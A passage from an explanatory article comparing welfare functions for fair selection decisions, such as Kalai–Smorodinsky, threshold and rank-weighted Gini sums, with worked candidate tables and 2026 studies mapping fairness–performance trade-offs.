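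The law can also give selectors a reason to compare alternatives to the usual cut-off. *Fairness vs Performance* explains that one question in discrimination cases is whether the selector could have achieved its goal with less inequality. A welfare objective is one way to generate alternatives for that comparison.

### Other welfare functions

Someone who wants to maximise welfare doesn't have to use alpha fairness. Some of the main alternatives, like alpha fairness, combine total utility with concern for the worse-off, while others replace the total with a different idea of a fair compromise.

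**Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution** gives every party the same share of the most it could gain, and makes that share as large as possible. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply it to a single prediction model that has to serve several groups. For each group, they divide the model's improvement over a crude baseline by the improvement that the best model for that group alone would make, and then maximise the lowest of these ratios. They prove that this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In one example, a model predicts the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age, and the possible improvement is about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white ones. A rule that minimises the largest absolute shortfall gets 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, who do worse than under the crude baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky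 solution gets 57% for both. The solution works badly for selections, though. Chen and Hooker note that if one party can gain only when the others gain nothing, the solution leaves everybody where they started, so if two candidates compete for one place, neither gets it. Allowing lotteries fixes that, but each candidate's expected gain as a share of the maximum is then their chance of a place, so the solution gives everybody the same chance, however badly off they are and however much they would benefit.

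**Threshold functions** give priority to anybody whose utility is within a fixed distance of the lowest. Hooker and Williams's version is equivalent to raising everybody in that range to the top of it and then adding up the utilities. If the distance is 10 and the lowest utility is 1.5, for example, everybody below 11.5 counts as 11.5. The table applies this to the four candidates, along with two rank-weighted sums:

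| Who gets the places | Threshold function, distance 10 | Rank-weighted sum | Rank-weighted sum after E applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 51 | 68 | 232 |
| A and C | 51 | 65 | 223 |
| B and C | 44 | 73 | 227 |
| A and D | 52.5 | 53.5 | 206.5 |
| B and D | 46 | 61.5 | 210.5 |
| C and D | 46 | 60.5 | 203.5 |

The threshold function selects A and D, the best-off and worst-off candidates, a pair that no value of alpha selects. Giving D a place raises the lowest utility. After that, B and C count the same with or without a place, so the other place goes to A. This flaw led Chen and Hooker to replace maximin with leximin, and their version selects C and D at the same distance. They also show that with three or more people, a threshold function's score can fall after a transfer to somebody worse off. With a distance of 3, utilities of 0, 2 and 4 score 10, but moving one unit from the person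 at 4 to the person at 2 lowers the score to 9. The function does satisfy a weaker condition, which concerns transfers from everybody above one level to everybody below another.

**Rank-weighted sums**, such as the earlier rule with weights of 5, 3 and 1, give lower utilities larger weights. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this family, known as generalized Gini welfare functions, and shows that putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives maximin, while letting each weight become vastly larger than the next gives leximin. In the table, the weights for four people are 7, 5, 3 and 1, which correspond to the ordinary Gini coefficient, and the sum selects B and C, as proportional fairness does. An advantage over alpha fairness is that adding the same constant to everybody's utility never changes the ranking, so it doesn't matter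 where zero is. A disadvantage is that irrelevant applicants can affect the result. Suppose E applies, with a baseline of 100 and nothing to gain from a place. The Gini weights for five people are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the sum now selects A and B, so C loses a place to A because E applied. Chen and Hooker also point out that the selector has to justify a whole list of weights instead of one number, that the optimisation has to attach each weight to the right person without knowing in advance who will rank where, and that weights that reproduce leximin vary so much in size that they cause numerical errors.

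### Mapping the whole trade-off

Each of these functions fixes in advance how to balance competing aims. Two papers from 2026 instead calculate every efficient compromise between the selector's benefit and a measure of fairness to those affected, so that people can choose after seeing the options. A compromise is efficient if no other compromise does better on one aim without doing worse on the other.

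*Fairness vs Performance* proves that every efficient rule sets a separate cut-off for each group on the probability of success. The proof covers all possible decision rules and a wide range of fairness measures, including equality between groups, maximin between groups and extra weight for the worse-off group. A researcher needs only the distribution of probabilities in each group to find the efficient rules by trying the possible cut-offs. In an example with two groups, the paper tests about four million combinations. The efficient rules set a limit that applies whatever software the selector uses, so they could help a court judge whether a less discriminatory rule was available.

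An efficient rule can still be unacceptable. Some efficient rules have an upper cut-off, so they select the people in a group who are least likely to succeed and reject the rest. The fairness measures allow this because they compare group averages and don't protect stronger candidates within a group.

In their "first-see-then-design" approach, Gupta and colleagues also consider rules that approve people with a probability that rises smoothly with their score, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a cut-off. These rules can fill gaps between the compromises that fixed cut-offs allow. They measured the share of the area between a poor reference point and the ideal point that each kind of rule covered. On test data from the German credit dataset, with separate rules for each group, smooth rules raised this share from 0.63 to 0.96 when fairness meant equal average utilities. When fairness meant raising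 the utility of the worst-off group, smooth rules made almost no difference, covering 0.97 compared with 0.98 for fixed cut-offs.

Seeing the options first shows people what would be lost by committing to equality or to the worst-off before they commit. But they still have to pick a point, and the selector, who usually runs the calculations and bears the loss, has an obvious interest in which one they pick. Alpha-fair selections could appear on the same kind of map, with W replacing the measure of fairness between groups. A bank could then see how much profit it would lose at alpha = 1 or alpha = 2, although it would first need a baseline and a benefit for every applicant.
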